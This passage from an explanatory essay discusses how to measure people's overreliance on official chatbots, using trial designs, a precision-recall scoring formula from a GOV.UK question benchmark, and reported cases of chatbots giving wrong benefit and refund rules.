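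Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording skepticism, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance separately. The separate figures would also suggest what to fix.

| What to record | How to record it | What might help if people fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Skepticism | Ask how likely the answer is to be right | Name the kinds of question that need checking |
| Attempted check | Log whether they open the rules, search or contact staff | Put the rule beside the answer |
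| Successful check | Ask what the rule is and where they found it | Rewrite the rule or show the exact passage |
| Final decision | Record whether they cancel, claim or wait | Offer staff who can deal with the case |

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why suspicion should be measured separately. Afterwards, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed it accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Some people may have exaggerated what they noticed when recalling it, but a vague suspicion seems to have made hardly any difference to their decisions.

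Asking people whether they doubt an answer can make them doubt it. To check for this, the airline could ask a random half of the participants during the task and the rest afterwards, then compare their decisions. The five right answers would show whether people reject good advice.

If agents answered the staff group's questions normally, the airline could compare how many right decisions people made with each source, after adjusting for the chatbot's real accuracy as in a break-even calculation. To learn whether people believe a wrong answer more readily from staff, some agents would have to read the planted error from a script. With more money, the airline could add a group that used the same chatbot without the airline's name, which would help isolate the effect of the brand.

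People in a trial may be more careful than passengers at a bus stop, so the test would be more useful for comparing sources than for predicting how many customers a mistake would mislead.

### Where people go if they avoid the official chatbot

A measure that makes people avoid an official chatbot helps only if they turn to a more reliable source. Suppose the chatbot misleads 10 of every 100 users, and a stern warning makes 30 of them stop using it. If those 30 read the official page instead and 5% of them get the rule wrong, the total number misled falls to 8 or 9. If they ask a general-purpose chatbot that misleads 20% of them, the total rises to 13.

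The research by Majithia and colleagues suggests why the second outcome is a real risk. They used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages, and tested general-purpose models on some of them. Another model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the reference. The score combines precision, the share of claims that the reference supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1:

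Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference has five facts and supports four of a model's eight claims, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, and the score is about 0.62. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of answers were right. A true claim that isn't in the reference also lowers the score.

The average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but scores for individual answers varied a lot. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, so most of its answers were very good and some were very bad. Someone who tried it on a few questions would probably be impressed and might stop checking its answers.

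Some of the bad answers could have cost people money. According to the Open Data Institute, one model gave the false answer that a parent needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another gave a pregnant woman the answer that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that leading chatbots answered many of its 22 questions accurately over ten weeks, but sometimes gave outdated rules or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. The consumer group Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said passengers always get a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed.

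None of these tests compared the models with an official chatbot or tracked where people went after a warning. Newer models have since surpassed the ones the Open Data Institute tested, so its scores are weak evidence about today's best models. The argument also depends on the official chatbot being the better source. That seems to be true of GOV.UK Chat, according to its makers, but New York's MyCity chatbot was bad enough that people were probably better off avoiding it.

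### When some overreliance is acceptable

Many people who ask an official chatbot have no expert to ask instead. Code for America found that people often look for help with benefits on public transit, at the playground or between jobs, when they can't wait on hold. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people have limited time and attention, and may rely on a model without checking its answers when a task demands more than they can manage. Skipping the check can be a sensible choice for someone with ten minutes before a shift.

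Suppose 100 people want to know whether they qualify for a benefit, and only 40 would get it right by themselves. If they all follow a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, 90 will get it right, 50 more than without it. Their overreliance rate will still be 100%, because they follow every wrong answer.

This argument is strongest when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A person may lose an hour applying for a benefit they can't get, but canceling a nonrefundable ticket can set them back far more than waiting a day for an expert would have.

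An organization can defend its chatbot as better than nothing only if people would otherwise have no help. If it closed its telephone line, it removed the better option itself, and it should compare the chatbot with the staff it could reasonably provide.
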